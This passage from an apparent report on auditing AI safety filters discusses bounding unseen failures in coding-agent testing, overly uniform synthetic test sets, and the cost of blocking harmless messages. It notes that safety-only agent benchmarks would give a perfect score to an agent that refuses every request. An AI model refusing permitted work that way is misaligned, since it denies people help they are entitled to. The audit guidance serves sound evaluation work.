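A developer who re-estimates the chance of seeing a new kind of failure after every batch of tests, and stops as soon as the estimate is low enough, may stop on a batch that happened to contain few new failures. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) designed an upper limit on this chance that stays valid whenever the developer stops. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions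 to show with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind.

Using a cheaper labeller reduced the number of carefully checked labels from 3,045 to 896, but the developer then had to run 8,943 sessions. This is worthwhile when running sessions costs little compared with hiring experts. The basic method requires test tasks that resemble real use, though an extended version allows the two to differ if the developer knows by how much. A 10% limit also doesn't account for severity, since an unseen failure could be a typing error or a deleted database.

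### How a good result can mislead

A company can fill every cell with easy examples. Röttger and colleagues describe a dataset of 459,800 test cases built from 26 sentence templates and about 600 descriptions of people. Such a dataset is sensible for testing whether a model treats groups differently, but it would be poor evidence that a filter recognises many kinds of harm. Similarly, 300 self-harm prompts made from three sentences and 100 names are closer to three examples than to 300, and Kaur's calculation would not apply to them.

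Synthetic examples can be too uniform, especially if the same language model wrote both the training data and the test. The filter may then learn that model's style. An auditor can group near-identical examples and count the groups, or ask people who haven't seen the dataset to write 50 new examples for each severe category. If the filter's recall in a category falls from 95% to 70% on the new examples, the original test examples for that category were probably too easy.

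Wider coverage can also block more harmless messages. Suppose a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones, and a company adds several categories to its filter.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Share of harmless messages blocked | 0.5% | 1% |
| Harmful messages caught | 600 | 800 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 4,995 | 9,990 |

The company catches 200 more harmful messages but blocks 4,995 more harmless ones, about 25 for each extra harmful message caught. That might be worthwhile if the filter targets instructions for building a weapon, but not if it targets mild rudeness. It also matters who is affected, since an imprecise self-harm filter may block messages from people describing their recovery or asking for help.

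Many tests would not reveal this problem. Of the 40 agent benchmarks, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score. Only one directly tests for excessive refusal. An audit should include safe examples in every cell, as Kang and colleagues did, and report wrongful blocks alongside recall. It should also estimate the number of wrongful blocks on ordinary traffic, because harmful messages are far rarer there than in a test set that is half harmful.

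### Who should audit, and when

The team that maintains the taxonomy can do the routine checks, since it knows the data and can fix mistakes quickly. It shouldn't be the only auditor, because it may choose a reference that makes its work look good or share the blind spots of the people who wrote the categories. An outside auditor should choose at least one reference and see the policy, the private test examples and a sample of fresh reports. Fluent speakers should check each language, and people with relevant experience, such as clinicians for self-harm, should check the severe categories. Two annotators would be better than one for assigning the gaps in each language portion. Onuoha and colleagues used one, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

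A reasonable schedule would be a monthly check of fresh reports, a full internal audit before each half-yearly revision of the taxonomy, and an outside audit once a year. Some events should trigger an earlier one:

| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| A death or serious injury linked to the product | The policy, examples and recall for that harm |
| Launch in a new language | Native examples, and detection in that language |
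| A new ability, such as making payments | Harmful actions that the dataset doesn't contain |
| A new filter or chatbot version | All the old cells, including those that used to do well |
| A rise in the estimated unseen share or in "other" | Reports that fit no category |
| A rise in complaints about blocked messages | Safe examples in the affected categories |

Each gap needs a deadline and a named person to fix it. Someone else should write new examples for the retest, because a filter trained on the auditor's original examples will probably catch those examples even if it still misses other cases of the same harm. If the company decides not to fix a gap, it should list the gap beside its published safety scores.
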